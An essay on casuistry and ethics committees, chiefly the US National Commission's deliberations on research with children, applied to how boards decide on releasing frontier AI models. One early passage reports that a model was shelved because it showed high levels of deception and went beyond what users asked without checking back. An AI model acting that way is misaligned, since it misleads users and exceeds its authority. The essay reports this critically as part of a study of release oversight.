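# Casuistry and frontier AI release decisions: can review boards agree on cases without sharing a moral theory?

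## What are casuistry, ethics committees and release decisions?

Casuistry is moral reasoning that judges a new case by comparing it with cases whose verdict is already settled, rather than starting from a moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. Its modern defenders hold that people who disagree about theory can still agree about cases. AI companies now make decisions that test this claim when they choose whether and how to release each new frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability of its time.

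Suppose a board of seven has until October 1 to decide whether to release one such model. One member is a utilitarian and wants an estimate of the total harm and benefit. Another believes that a company may not impose a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, whatever the benefit. A third follows Catholic moral teaching, and a fourth distrusts moral theories altogether. The board has the test results and must approve the release, reject it, or approve it with limits. It has no time to settle which member's moral outlook is correct. Can the members still agree, and would their agreement be worth anything?

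OpenAI faced a decision like this in September 2026 over GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company dropped the release on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one making it.

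### Casuistry, theory and principles

The word "casuistry" comes from the Latin *casus*, meaning "case". The philosopher Tom Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, explains that a casuist starts from paradigm cases, whose verdicts nearly everyone accepts, and compares their main features with those of the case at hand. Maxims, which are short rules of thumb such as "do no harm", help with the comparison and carry weight in a case without settling it alone. Beauchamp likens the process to case law, in which one judge's ruling gains authority over later judges who face similar facts, and legal rules develop slowly from the rulings.

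A utilitarian starts instead from the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's welfare, and deduces a verdict from that theory and the facts. This is a problem for a board whose members hold different moral theories, because those who reject utilitarianism have no reason to accept a verdict deduced from it.

Beauchamp defends a third method, which he developed with James Childress. It groups the principles of medical ethics under respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs) and justice. Each principle is binding unless another overrides it. The principles are abstract, so people who use them have to "specify" them by adding enough detail to guide a decision. Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also runs a clinical trial, and so owes future patients useful knowledge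 and present patients the best care. One specification bars such doctors from enrolling their own patients, while another allows it if they disclose both roles and any conflict of interest.

The imaginary board would discuss its model differently under each method. A utilitarian would ask for a forecast of the release's consequences. A follower of the four principles would ask whether the good the model would do its users outweighs the duty not to cause harm. A casuist would ask which earlier release this one most resembles, what the developer did then, and whether the new model differs in a way that matters.

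Beauchamp doubts that casuistry is a real rival to principles. He argues that facts alone yield no verdict. Nothing follows about what S should do from "M cannot survive without S's bone marrow" until someone adds a value premise such as "everyone ought to help others survive by donating". A casuist who picks out a paradigm case has already relied on some such premise. Albert Jonsen, who helped revive casuistry, holds that maxims supply the values and that the casuist decides which maxim should rule the case. Beauchamp considers this the same as using principles. He has a point, but it only partly undermines the hope that a mixed board can agree. The members need to share some maxims and a sense of their weight in the case, but not a view of why the maxims are true.

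Casuistry goes back to the Latin tradition that began with Cicero, in which teachers trained students to argue from principles and earlier cases together. It reached its height between about 1550 and 1650, when Jesuit priests relied on manuals of worked cases to judge what they heard in confession. Beauchamp attributes its later decline to the ease with which rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions. Blaise Pascal's attack on lax confessors in the 1650s also helped turn the word into an insult. The revival dates from 1988, when the first edition of Jonsen and Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1990) appeared, a history which argues that the fault lay in the method's misuse. In *Principles, First or Last?*, a review of the book, Gaffney traces their interest in casuistry to their work with the National Commission, which Congress created in 1974 to work out how to protect people in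 medical and behavioral studies. According to Toulmin, its members agreed on what to recommend but disagreed about why.

### Four kinds of committee

The term "ethics committee" covers bodies with very different powers, so evidence about one may not apply to another.

National commissions write policy. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions*, an encyclopedia article, counts six general ones at the federal level in the United States between 1974 and 2004. The first, the National Commission, sat until 1978, and its work contributed to the first federal regulations on research with human subjects. These commissions have years to deliberate but cannot enforce anything. Morris Abram, who chaired a later commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf wrote that a commission needs something close to unanimity to have any effect because it "has only the power of persuasion", whereas a court or a legislature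 can act on a bare majority (cited in Benjamin, 1995, *The Value of Consensus*).

Doctors, patient and family have to settle on one treatment plan, and when they cannot agree they may ask a hospital ethics committee for advice. Such committees also draft hospital policy, and they can stop without reaching a decision. Benjamin retells the bioethicist Ruth Macklin's account of a committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse lifesaving blood transfusions, as other adult Witnesses could. Some of the doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient. The committee finally described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and the clinician. A release board cannot leave the question open in this way. If it reaches no view by the release date, the company either keeps the model internal or releases it anyway, and one side of the argument gets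 the outcome it wanted without the board having agreed to it.

An institutional review board, or IRB, approves research on human subjects before it starts. The rules of the US Food and Drug Administration, in the eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, let the board approve a study, require changes to it, or disapprove it. Approval requires a majority of the members present at a meeting, and at least one member present must have main concerns outside science. A board that disapproves a study must state its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. The board reviews approved research at least once a year and can suspend or end its approval, for instance after unexpected serious harm to subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) contains the same three verdicts and majority rule for research under the wider federal policy.

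A release board is any group, inside or outside a company, that approves, advises on or can stop the release of a model. It most resembles an IRB, since its "yes, with limits" is much the same verdict as an IRB's "approve with changes". But under the FDA's rules, an IRB should leave out of its risk assessment the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, whereas a release board's main concern is what strangers will later do with the model. Officials of a hospital or university can block research that their IRB has approved, but they cannot approve research that it has not. Whether a release board can similarly bind company executives depends on who set it up and under what rules. A board that can only advise, like Abram's commission, needs near-unanimity to have influence, while a majority is enough for a board with a veto.

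### The options in a release decision

A release decision is a company's choice of whether to make a model available and, if so, to whom, in what form and with what safeguards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven. Four broad options cover most of what a board would discuss.

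| Option | Who can use the model | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Google's Flamingo | Yes |
| Vetted users | Organizations that the developer has checked | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes |
| Public interface | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | DeepSeek's R1 | No |

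OpenAI no longer treats internal use of a model as a default that needs no decision. In August 2026 the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later dropped, and that it had paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's safety notes for the launch describe an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended and can block it from internal use.

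The middle two options can apply to one model at the same time. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. A developer can also move from one option to the next over time, which is known as staged release. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic took less than three months to go from giving a handful of organizations access to its Mythos-class models to releasing a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So a board that wants to approve a release with limits has many to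 choose from and can loosen them later.

It can also tighten them later, as long as the model stays on computers that the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, in which the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. For example, Anthropic at one point listed Claude Mythos 5 as unavailable, and restored it to a set of US organizations once the government had lifted export controls. Revoking access stops future use but doesn't undo earlier harm, such as a break-in to a hospital's network that someone has already used the model to carry out.

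A review board can revisit a decision to keep a model closed, but it cannot undo the release of open weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has stored a copy can keep it and pass it on. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot force them to install a fix. Developers release the weights of capable models as well as weak ones. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model in OpenAI's own tests of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

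### Four ways for a group to agree

Members who sign the same recommendation may have agreed in quite different senses. Benjamin separates four.

- Complete consensus is agreement on both the recommendation and the arguments for it. Example: a question is so new that no member arrives with a firm position, and discussion brings them all to one answer for the same reasons.
- Overlapping consensus is agreement on the recommendation for different reasons. Example: on the National Commission, Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones in support of the same advice.
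- Compromise is mutual concession, after which each side still holds its own view. Example: Britain's Warnock committee on fertility and embryology, which sat from 1982 to 1984, proposed to permit research on human embryos for 14 days after fertilization and to forbid it from then on.
- Majority vote is agreement on a procedure. Example: a committee is stuck between two recommendations, every member prefers either one to silence, and all consent to back whichever gets more votes.

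Benjamin thinks it matters that the members in the last example agreed to vote. If some had objected to settling the question that way, the result would be the position only of those who voted for it, and the committee could not present it as its own.

Benjamin takes the phrase "overlapping consensus" from John Rawls, who applied it to citizens with different religions and philosophies who accept the same basic principles of justice. Committee members can agree on much less, such as a single verdict. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "incompletely theorized agreement" when people settle on an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. Case-level consensus is a broader term for agreement on what to do in one case, whether or not people share the same reasons, and it includes Benjamin's first two forms.

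Jonsen and Toulmin's claim depends on the second form, in which members reach the same answer from different starting points. Members of a divided committee who compromise still disagree about the case. The two are easy to confuse in release decisions because there are so many intermediate options. Suppose the imaginary board picks "vetted users only". All seven members may think this is the right treatment for a model with these abilities. Or three may have wanted no release and four a public one, and they settled on a position between the two, much as the Warnock committee did at 14 days. The announcement would be the same in either case. The difference would show when the board considered the next model, since parties to a compromise, as Benjamin notes, may keep trying to win the others over and reopen the question.

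Agreement can also come too easily. Benjamin cites the report on access to health care by the commission that Abram chaired. The commission's staff wanted to call health care a right, but most commissioners did not, so the report used the language of a societal obligation to provide access. The philosopher Baruch Brody complained that this wording hid a disagreement about distributive justice that the public needed to see. He thought the commission should have set out the rival theories and asked society to choose. His criticism applies to any method that reaches agreement by leaving theory aside.

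Benjamin himself holds that a consensus deserves moral weight only if the group has access to all the relevant expertise, gives every reasonable position a fair hearing, and reaches its view without pressure and without any faction in control. In 1988, a group of 33 physicians, bioethicists and medical economists from ten countries agreed on guidelines for stopping medical treatment. Benjamin faults the group on this ground because it included no patients or nurses. A release board made up entirely of a company's engineers and executives would fail the same test, even if its members agreed readily.

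## Did the US National Commission agree on cases without agreeing on principles?

The National Commission grew out of a series of scandals in medical research. In the best known, the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated to observe the natural course of the disease. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. At the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. Congress responded with the National Research Act, which became law on July 12, 1974, according to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979).

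The act required the commission to identify the ethical principles that should underlie research on human subjects and to write rules for research with particular groups, including fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. Toulmin claims that the members wrote the rules together without agreeing on the principles.

### The commission and Toulmin's claim

Kenneth Ryan, an obstetrician at Harvard, chaired the commission. The other ten members were two more physicians, two behavioral scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists (Jonsen and Karen Lebacqz, a professor of Christian ethics), and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, *Research Involving Children*, 1977). Drawing on his time on the commission's staff, Gray (1995) reports in *Bioethics Commissions* that the law allowed no more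 than five researchers among the eleven, and that the members met every month on a Friday and Saturday, with a dinner or other social occasion on the Friday night. They had four months to produce their first report, on fetal research, and had issued ten reports by 1978.

In February 1976 the commission's members spent four days discussing principles at the Belmont conference center in Maryland. They returned to the subject at their monthly meetings, and these discussions led to *The Belmont Report* (1978), a short statement of three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain consent. Beneficence requires them to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose their subjects fairly. Beauchamp, then a philosopher on the staff, wrote almost all of the report.

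Toulmin also worked on the staff. In a 1981 article that Benjamin quotes, he wrote that the members usually agreed even on detailed recommendations but justified them differently, and "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He came to suspect that the members reached a conclusion together first, and that each then appealed to principles to square it with his or her other beliefs, which was not the official purpose of those appeals. If so, the principles did little to support the conclusion.

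Toulmin and Jonsen later built a general account of moral knowledge on this experience. In their view, the commissioners were sure what was at stake in particular kinds of situation but less sure of any principle they cited to explain it. They hold that moral understanding lies mainly in recognizing clear examples of cruelty or kindness, fairness or unfairness, whose merits "even a small child 'knows at a glance'". A person can be certain that it was wrong to leave the men in the Tuskegee study untreated without knowing whether a utilitarian or a Kantian better explains why. If a moral theory approved of the study, most people would give up the theory before changing their minds about the case.

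Toulmin himself gave Tuskegee this role in a 2004 interview with HHS, the US health department. He said nobody would defend the study, so it gave the commissioners "a backstop" against which to compare the questions that troubled them. But he misdescribed it as experiments in which researchers injected Black patients with cancerous substances. He seems to have confused it with the Brooklyn case.

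The confusion does no harm if a backstop only has to be obviously wrong, since both studies were. It would matter more if the members had needed to compare Tuskegee closely with other cases. Tuskegee combined deception, a lack of consent, withheld treatment and the choice of poor Black men as subjects. A new study might share only one of these features, and people who agree that Tuskegee was wrong can disagree about which feature counts most. The commission's hardest question was of this kind, because it concerned research that conscientious doctors wanted to do for good reasons.

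### The question that stalled the commission

The members had little trouble agreeing to allow two kinds of research on children. The first was research with no more than "minimal risk", meaning the level of harm that healthy children normally face in daily life or in a routine checkup, such as having a blood sample taken. The second was research with greater risk in which an experimental treatment might directly benefit the child who received it. The likely benefit had to justify the risk, and the balance of benefit and risk had to be at least as good as with other available treatments.

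That left research with more than minimal risk and no prospect of benefit to the child. Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, told a later presidential council on bioethics that this question had brought the deliberations "grinding to a halt" for about a year. Some members argued that a strict limit would bring pediatric research to a standstill, with grave consequences for children who fell ill in the future. Others replied that to expose a child to risk for the sake of other people was to use a person without consent. Most members stood somewhere between the two groups and were reluctant to choose. In the end the commission voted nine to two to let an institutional review board approve such research on three special conditions:

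- The risk is only a "minor increase" over minimal risk.
- The procedure is reasonably similar to what the children already experience, or can expect to, because of their condition.
- The study is likely to produce knowledge of "vital importance" for understanding or treating that condition.

The parents also had to give permission, and a child of seven or older normally had to agree. Suppose researchers studying leukemia want to take a sample of spinal fluid that a patient's treatment does not require. A child with leukemia may have had several spinal taps already, so one more might meet the condition about similar experience, but the same procedure on a healthy child would not.

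The dissenters were Robert Cooke, a pediatrician, and Robert Turtle, a lawyer. Cooke objected that infants and young children do not volunteer for research; their parents volunteer them. He would have let parents permit a risk only slightly greater than that of everyday life, if a parent took part and could withdraw the child. He also warned that review boards would interpret "minor" in very different ways, because the commission had given them no guidelines or examples. In a 2004 interview with HHS, he recalled a case in which dialysis had passed as a minor increase in risk. Finally, he objected that the majority could justify the recommendation only by the principle of utility, that is, by the benefit to others. He thought this showed how "perilous" the recommendation was, though he did not call it a breach of ethics.

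Turtle was harsher, calling the majority's distinctions "shams" and its reasoning strictly utilitarian. The majority had reasoned that a procedure with some added risk was close to normal life for a sick child. He answered that a child who already suffers more than others has a claim to more protection. Illness can leave a child less able to object, and during a long hospital stay the staff may act as substitute parents. The real parents may find it hard to refuse the doctor who is treating their child. Some of the majority had pointed out that parents may let their children ski or play contact sports. Turtle replied that healthy children do these things too, so the example could not justify a separate rule for sick ones.

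Ryan, the chairman, replied that research on a disease needs children who have the disease, so the rule would not shift the burden from healthy children to sick ones. This is a fair answer to Turtle's fear that researchers would pick sick children when healthy ones would do. But it does not answer his more basic objection that these children would bear a risk for other people's benefit because they happened to be ill.

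Turtle's dissent also used casuistry. He took the limit for healthy children as settled and denied that illness could justify relaxing it. He also appealed to beneficence and justice, two of the principles the majority had cited. So on their hardest question, the commissioners shared principles and a settled case but still disagreed on the verdict, which is nearly the reverse of what Toulmin described.

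The majority's published reasons do not fit Toulmin's description very well either. Height, King, Louisell, Ryan and Seldin signed one statement of reasons, and Brady, Jonsen, Lebacqz, Stellar, Louisell and Ryan signed another. Both groups relied on beneficence, respect for persons and justice, rather than Catholic or humanist doctrine, and differed mainly over how these principles fit together. Seldin's group spoke of balancing the principles and setting priorities when they conflict, while Jonsen's held that research must satisfy all three to be ethical. The members may well have had religious or secular reasons for accepting the principles, and Toulmin was there to hear them, but in print they disagreed about much less than his account suggests. The philosopher Dan Brock likewise notes, in the National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse*, that the commission argued for its recommendations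 and set out the principles behind them in the Belmont Report.

Toulmin and Beauchamp are not neutral witnesses, since Toulmin went on to champion cases and Beauchamp principles. Jonsen took a middle position in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, his address to a later national commission. He said the National Commission's members believed in principles but "worked as casuists". They treated each principle as binding in general, then argued over whether a particular kind of research justified an exception. Jonsen's account fits the children's report better than Toulmin's or Beauchamp's does. The members used their principles to identify what needed justifying, and used comparisons (with skiing, a checkup, and a sick child's ordinary treatment) to decide whether the justification was good enough.

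### Consensus, compromise or majority vote?

The commission adopted nine of its ten recommendations on children unanimously, but the members' separate statements show that some of them had bargained, so the unanimity is weaker support for Toulmin than it appears. Turtle wrote that his colleagues had reached "accommodations" with him on everything except sick children. He had worried about parents consenting on a child's behalf, so the commission also required the child's agreement and made the child's objection binding in research that offered no direct benefit. He had feared that officials would draft children into risky research during a health scare, so the commission provided for Congress to have a chance to intervene first. Louisell, who voted with the majority, had also insisted on congressional review. He compared using children in risky research that could not benefit them to drafting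 young people for national defense, and doubted that anything less than an essential social need could justify it.

Bargaining does not always end in compromise in Benjamin's sense, in which each side still holds its original view, because an added safeguard can remove what a member objected to. Turtle described his worries about parental consent as "dealt with", so he seems to have joined a real consensus on that point. Cooke, however, recalled in 2004 that he had given "a little bit of ground" in return for requiring parents to take an active part in the research, and that even this had not satisfied him. Both could vote for the same recommendation, and nobody could tell from the vote that Turtle was persuaded while Cooke was only putting up with it.

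The recommendation on risky research without benefit was a majority decision, and its content also looks like a compromise. A "minor increase" falls between the minimal-risk limit that some members wanted and the looser limit that others thought research needed. Toulmin acknowledged in the 2004 interview that perhaps two of the eleven members still disagreed with the rest at the end of each topic. That is a high level of agreement for such a mixed group, but a board that needed unanimity would have failed to act each time.

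The commission reached agreement on another hard question by postponing it. Members wondered whether an epidemic might justify testing a vaccine on children at a higher risk than the rules allowed. Jonsen's group explained that the commission preferred not to settle this "in the abstract". It recommended that a national ethics board and the responsible cabinet secretary decide when an actual case arose, after public comment. A casuist has good reason to wait for the details of a case. Waiting also allowed members who would have disagreed about the epidemic to vote for the same recommendation. But the plan depended on a board that could take up the question later, and according to Jonsen, by 1998 that board existed only as a requirement in the federal regulations, which was ignored.

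The commission is also hard to treat as evidence about cases, because its members wrote policy for whole classes of research and left review boards at hospitals and universities to approve or reject individual studies. Two members could support the words "minor increase" while one had in mind an extra blood sample and the other dialysis. They would then agree on the rule but disagree about the first study they had to judge. John Arras, in *Getting Down to Cases*, raises a related concern about how Jonsen and Toulmin's method deals with indeterminacy and consensus. The commission's record cannot settle whether review boards reach the same verdict on the same study, but researchers have measured this.

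This matters for release boards because they have less room to be vague. The imaginary board of seven could agree to release models that add only "a minor increase in risk" and then discover, once it had test results, that its members meant different things by that phrase.

### Why people with different theories might agree

The commission's members agreed on a great deal, however one classifies the agreement. There are several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions about when another committee could do the same.

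One explanation is that rival moral theories often recommend the same act. A utilitarian can condemn the Tuskegee study for the suffering and deaths it caused, a Kantian because the researchers deceived the men and used them merely as a means, and a Catholic because it violated human dignity. Benjamin remarks that bioethicists can often construct both utilitarian and Kantian arguments for one conclusion. If this explanation is right, agreement should fail where the theories diverge, as they typically do over policies that benefit many people by imposing a risk on a few who have not consented. The commission split over this kind of policy. A release board should expect similar disagreement, since a new model can help millions of users while exposing other people to risks they never accepted.

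Another explanation, from Jonsen and Toulmin, is that people share paradigm cases more firmly than they share theories. Beauchamp's recollections partly support this. He says the members constantly had Tuskegee, the Brooklyn hospital and the Nazi experiments in view, and that these cases had left them wary of justifying research by its benefit to the public. Such agreement should weaken as new cases move away from the familiar examples. It can also depend on the period. Cooke described a study he had done years before the commission on how heat stress affects babies. He and his colleagues used Black babies from an orphanage and took blood samples, all without anyone's consent. They justified this by the number of babies worldwide who died of summer diarrhea, and by finding adoptive homes for the subjects. He later called the study "totally unethical" and believed that even honest researchers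 of the time had not appreciated what they were doing. An experienced, well-meaning doctor could therefore fail to see what was wrong with such a case, which is a problem for the idea that people know clear wrongs at a glance.

The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt distrusted the agreement itself, arguing that officials who appoint an ethics commission choose people whose outlooks are already close enough for them to work together. If so, their consensus is better evidence of how they were selected than of what is moral, and a commission with more radically opposed members would not have agreed. There is some support for this in the record. Gray writes that officials may pick members whose views they find congenial. Cooke thought his own appointment was "loaded" because he knew the main author of the legislation, and one of his former trainees was among those making the decisions.

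But some facts about the commission don't fit Engelhardt's objection. Louisell was strongly opposed to abortion and Ryan ran a department of obstetrics, and Gray recalls that the members' deep division over abortion could have destroyed their working relations. Cooke, who had the inside connections, was one of the hardest to win over, and named "obstinacy" as his most valuable contribution. The selection was narrower in another way. The members were distinguished professionals, chosen under a law that reserved five places for researchers, and none served as a prisoner, a patient in an institution or a parent of a child in a study. They differed more about religion and abortion than about whether medical research was worth doing. A release board whose members all work in AI could have a similar blind spot, even if it included a Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian.

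Gray suggests that the agreement had more ordinary causes. The membership stayed the same throughout, apart from two deaths. The members got to know one another over dinner, worked under a tight deadline at the start, and fell into the habit of taking each other's views very seriously. He adds that they were more interested in finding recommendations they could agree on than in arguing for them rigorously. This weakens Toulmin's argument. He inferred from the lack of an agreed justification that the members' certainty came from something else, but they may simply have put less effort into finding a justification. Still, another board can copy the habit of looking for common ground, unlike the shared memory of Tuskegee.

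### Sunstein's agreements and Rawls's consensus

Cass Sunstein and John Rawls both explain how people can cooperate without sharing a moral theory, but they describe different kinds of agreement.

Sunstein started from the work of judges, who must decide a case together even though they may hold very different views about the purpose of punishment or the basis of free speech. In his account, they often agree on a result and a modest reason for it, such as a likeness to an earlier case, and say nothing about the deeper theory. People do this outside courts too. One person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another because the ecosystem is useful to humans, and both can support the same law. Sunstein advises people who are stuck on an abstract question to move to particulars, which he thinks saves time and lets people live together without attacking one another's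 deepest beliefs. He does not claim that the results must be just, since people can agree on a bad outcome as easily as on a good one.

Rawls's overlapping consensus concerns the basic principles of justice for a whole society. In Benjamin's example, one citizen accepts a conception of justice on religious grounds and another derives it from Kant or Mill. Rawls requires the agreement to be sincere, unlike a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough to get its way. Sunstein recommends moving to particulars, whereas Rawls expects people in deep conflict to move to more abstract ideas that they can all accept.

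| | Sunstein: incompletely theorized agreement | Rawls: overlapping consensus |
|---|---|---|
| What people agree on | A particular outcome, with a modest reason | Basic principles of justice |
| What they leave open | The theory behind the outcome | The religion or philosophy behind the principles |
| Response to deadlock | Turn to particulars | Turn to more abstract ideas |
| What it provides for the next case | An example to compare | Principles to apply |

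Toulmin's account of the commission is close to Sunstein's picture. The Belmont Report, the commission's best-known document, looks more like a small version of Rawls's, since a Catholic and a humanist can each accept respect for persons for their own reasons. The report also shows how much disagreement a shared principle can hide. Jonsen, who sat on the commission, reads it as giving clear priority to consent and says that "beneficence", one of its three principles, does not refer to the good of society. Beauchamp, who drafted the report, says that beneficence in research has to include benefit to the public, and he rejects ranking any one principle above the others. Sunstein calls this an incompletely specified agreement, in which people accept a general statement but differ over what it requires.

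The commission's members therefore accepted the same broad principles and most of the same recommendations, but they had no shared account of how to get from one to the other when the principles conflicted. Toulmin noticed this too, saying in 2004 that the members had been too easily satisfied with stating the principles and had not thought enough about how to balance them.

### What such agreement is worth

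Agreement among people who start from different premises is some evidence that their conclusion is sound, because a mistake in any one premise would not be enough to overturn it. Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question, each reasoning independently from a different theory and each with a 70 percent chance of being right. All three will be right about 34 percent of the time and all three wrong about 3 percent of the time, so when they agree, they will be right about 93 percent of the time.

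The calculation depends on the members judging independently. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, or two of them follow the third, their agreement may be no better as evidence than one member's opinion. By this reasoning, the selection Engelhardt complains about and Gray's friendly dinners both weaken the commission's consensus as evidence, though neither makes it worthless. The dinners may also have made the members more willing to listen to objections, which would improve each person's judgment. Benjamin mentions some practical defenses against "groupthink", the tendency of a close group to value unanimity over a realistic look at the alternatives. A chair can ask members directly for their doubts, or appoint someone to argue against the majority.

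Benjamin concludes that if a group has met his conditions for a consensus with moral weight, those who reject its recommendation have to show what is wrong with it. He does not take the agreement as proof that the group is right.

This kind of agreement can harm people who are not in the room. Brody was not the only critic when the later President's Commission, which Abram chaired, gave up the "right" to health care to keep its members together. Ronald Bayer, who reviewed the commission's deliberations, objected on more political grounds. He argued that talk of rights had become the most powerful language available to people making claims on an unequal society. By replacing it with talk of society's obligations, the commission took that language away from those whom the health system served badly, and treated reform as something that powerful people grant when they recognize a duty. If Bayer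 is right, the change favored one side, though the commissioners may have seen it as a way to avoid taking sides on theory.

Silence about theory is less harmful when a committee is open about what it has left unsettled. Benjamin sat on a committee that proposed principles for allocating donated organs in the United States. Its members disagreed about how to weigh the greatest medical benefit against fairness to everyone on the waiting list. They recommended giving the two equal weight and said openly that this was a compromise many people's personal morality would not support. A subcommittee also split three to two in a straw vote on whether patients whose drinking had destroyed their livers should compete equally for new ones. The committee then published the arguments on each side without taking a position.

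The National Commission was similarly candid about research on children. It printed the majority's two sets of reasons, both dissents and the chairman's reply, so readers in 1977 could see that the nine-to-two vote had not resolved a serious objection. Cooke never gave up that objection, and when a later commission proposed what he saw as the same ground rules for research on people with limited capacity to make decisions, he gathered a group to oppose it.

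## How does reasoning from a settled case to a new one work?

The National Commission's members compared research on sick children with skiing and routine checkups, but they left no instructions for making such comparisons. Tallmon (2001) observes in *Casuistry* that the early casuists also worked on sins and penances without explaining their method. Jonsen tried to explain it in a 1991 article for hospital ethicists. He divided the work into morphology (finding the circumstances and maxims inside a case), taxonomy (placing the case in a series that starts from a paradigm) and kinetics (seeing how the verdict shifts as the circumstances change). Philosophers of law have since given a more exact account of precedent, which shows how many new cases a single decision settles.

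### Jonsen's method applied to one death

In January 1988 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed "It's Over, Debbie", an anonymous one-page report by a doctor training in gynecology. Stanford's *Second Paper Assignment* reprints it in full. A nurse phoned the doctor in the middle of the night about a patient on a ward where the doctor did not usually work. Debbie was 20, weighed 80 pounds and was dying of ovarian cancer. Chemotherapy had failed. She had not eaten or slept for two days, she was fighting for breath, and she kept vomiting, apparently because of an alcohol drip meant to sedate her. An older woman stood holding her hand. Debbie's only words to the doctor were "Let's get this over with." The doctor had the nurse draw up 20 milligrams of morphine, and told Debbie and the older woman that it would let Debbie rest and that they should say goodbye. The doctor then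 injected the morphine, and Debbie stopped breathing within minutes.

Jonsen took the term "morphology" from biology. In his picture, the circumstances of a case stand around a center made up of maxims, and in a hard case the maxims conflict. To find them, a clinician works through four topics that come up in every medical case. Applied to Debbie, they give the following:

- **Medical indications.** The cancer was terminal and no treatment aimed at a cure remained. But some of her misery came from the sedation, which another doctor could have changed.
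- **Patient preferences.** She spoke five words. They may have been a request to die, or she may have wanted the doctor to hurry up and help her.
- **Quality of life.** She was suffering badly and had little time left.
- **Context.** The doctor was exhausted, had never met her, and consulted none of the doctors who were treating her.

Each topic leads to further questions. Under patient preferences, Jonsen wants the clinician to ask whether the patient understands her situation and whether anyone is pressuring her. Debbie's doctor asked neither question. The maxim "relieve suffering whenever possible" favored acting at once, and "do no harm" counted against a lethal dose. The maxim that patients should decide about their own treatment didn't clearly support either side, because nobody had found out what Debbie wanted.

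The next step is to line up similar cases, starting from one whose verdict is clear. Jonsen's own example concerns life support. It begins with patients whose brains have died, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body, and moves on to patients in a persistent vegetative state and then to those with reduced mental capacity. People agree at the start of the line and disagree more as it goes on. A line for Debbie might run from a clear wrong to a case that most doctors would accept:

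1. A doctor gives a lethal injection to a patient who wants to live.
2. Debbie's doctor injects the morphine.
3. A doctor gives the same injection to a patient he knows well, after weeks of clear requests.
4. Timothy Quill, a doctor in New York State, prescribes drugs to his longtime patient Diane, knowing that she may use them to end her life.
5. A doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to ease her breathing, accepting a risk that it will shorten her life.
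6. A man with a terminal heart condition can stay alive only on a ventilator and under heavy sedation. His wife, judging that he would rather have a few days in which he could talk to his family, has both withdrawn.

The last case comes from Tallmon, and the Diane case is well known in medical ethics. Debbie's place near the top of the line reflects how doctors reacted. In *It's still not over, Debbie*, a doctor who had treated many women with ovarian cancer recalls that many colleagues thought the injection was plainly wrong and a rush to judgment. According to Time's *The Doctor Decided on Death*, most physicians shared the American Medical Association's position that a doctor may sometimes withhold life-sustaining treatment but should never intentionally cause death. Others directed their anger elsewhere, including the neurologist Ronald Cranford, who thought the "real criminals" were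 Debbie's regular doctors, who had failed to control her pain.

Kinetics applies when a circumstance changes. Suppose the doctor had given small doses of morphine until Debbie could breathe comfortably, and had then stopped. The case would move down the line to accepted care, and nearly everyone's verdict would change with it. Now suppose Debbie had asked her own doctor for a lethal injection every day for a month. Two people who both condemned the act in the real case might disagree about this one. Someone who objected because nobody checked what she wanted might now approve, while someone who holds that doctors must never intentionally kill would not.

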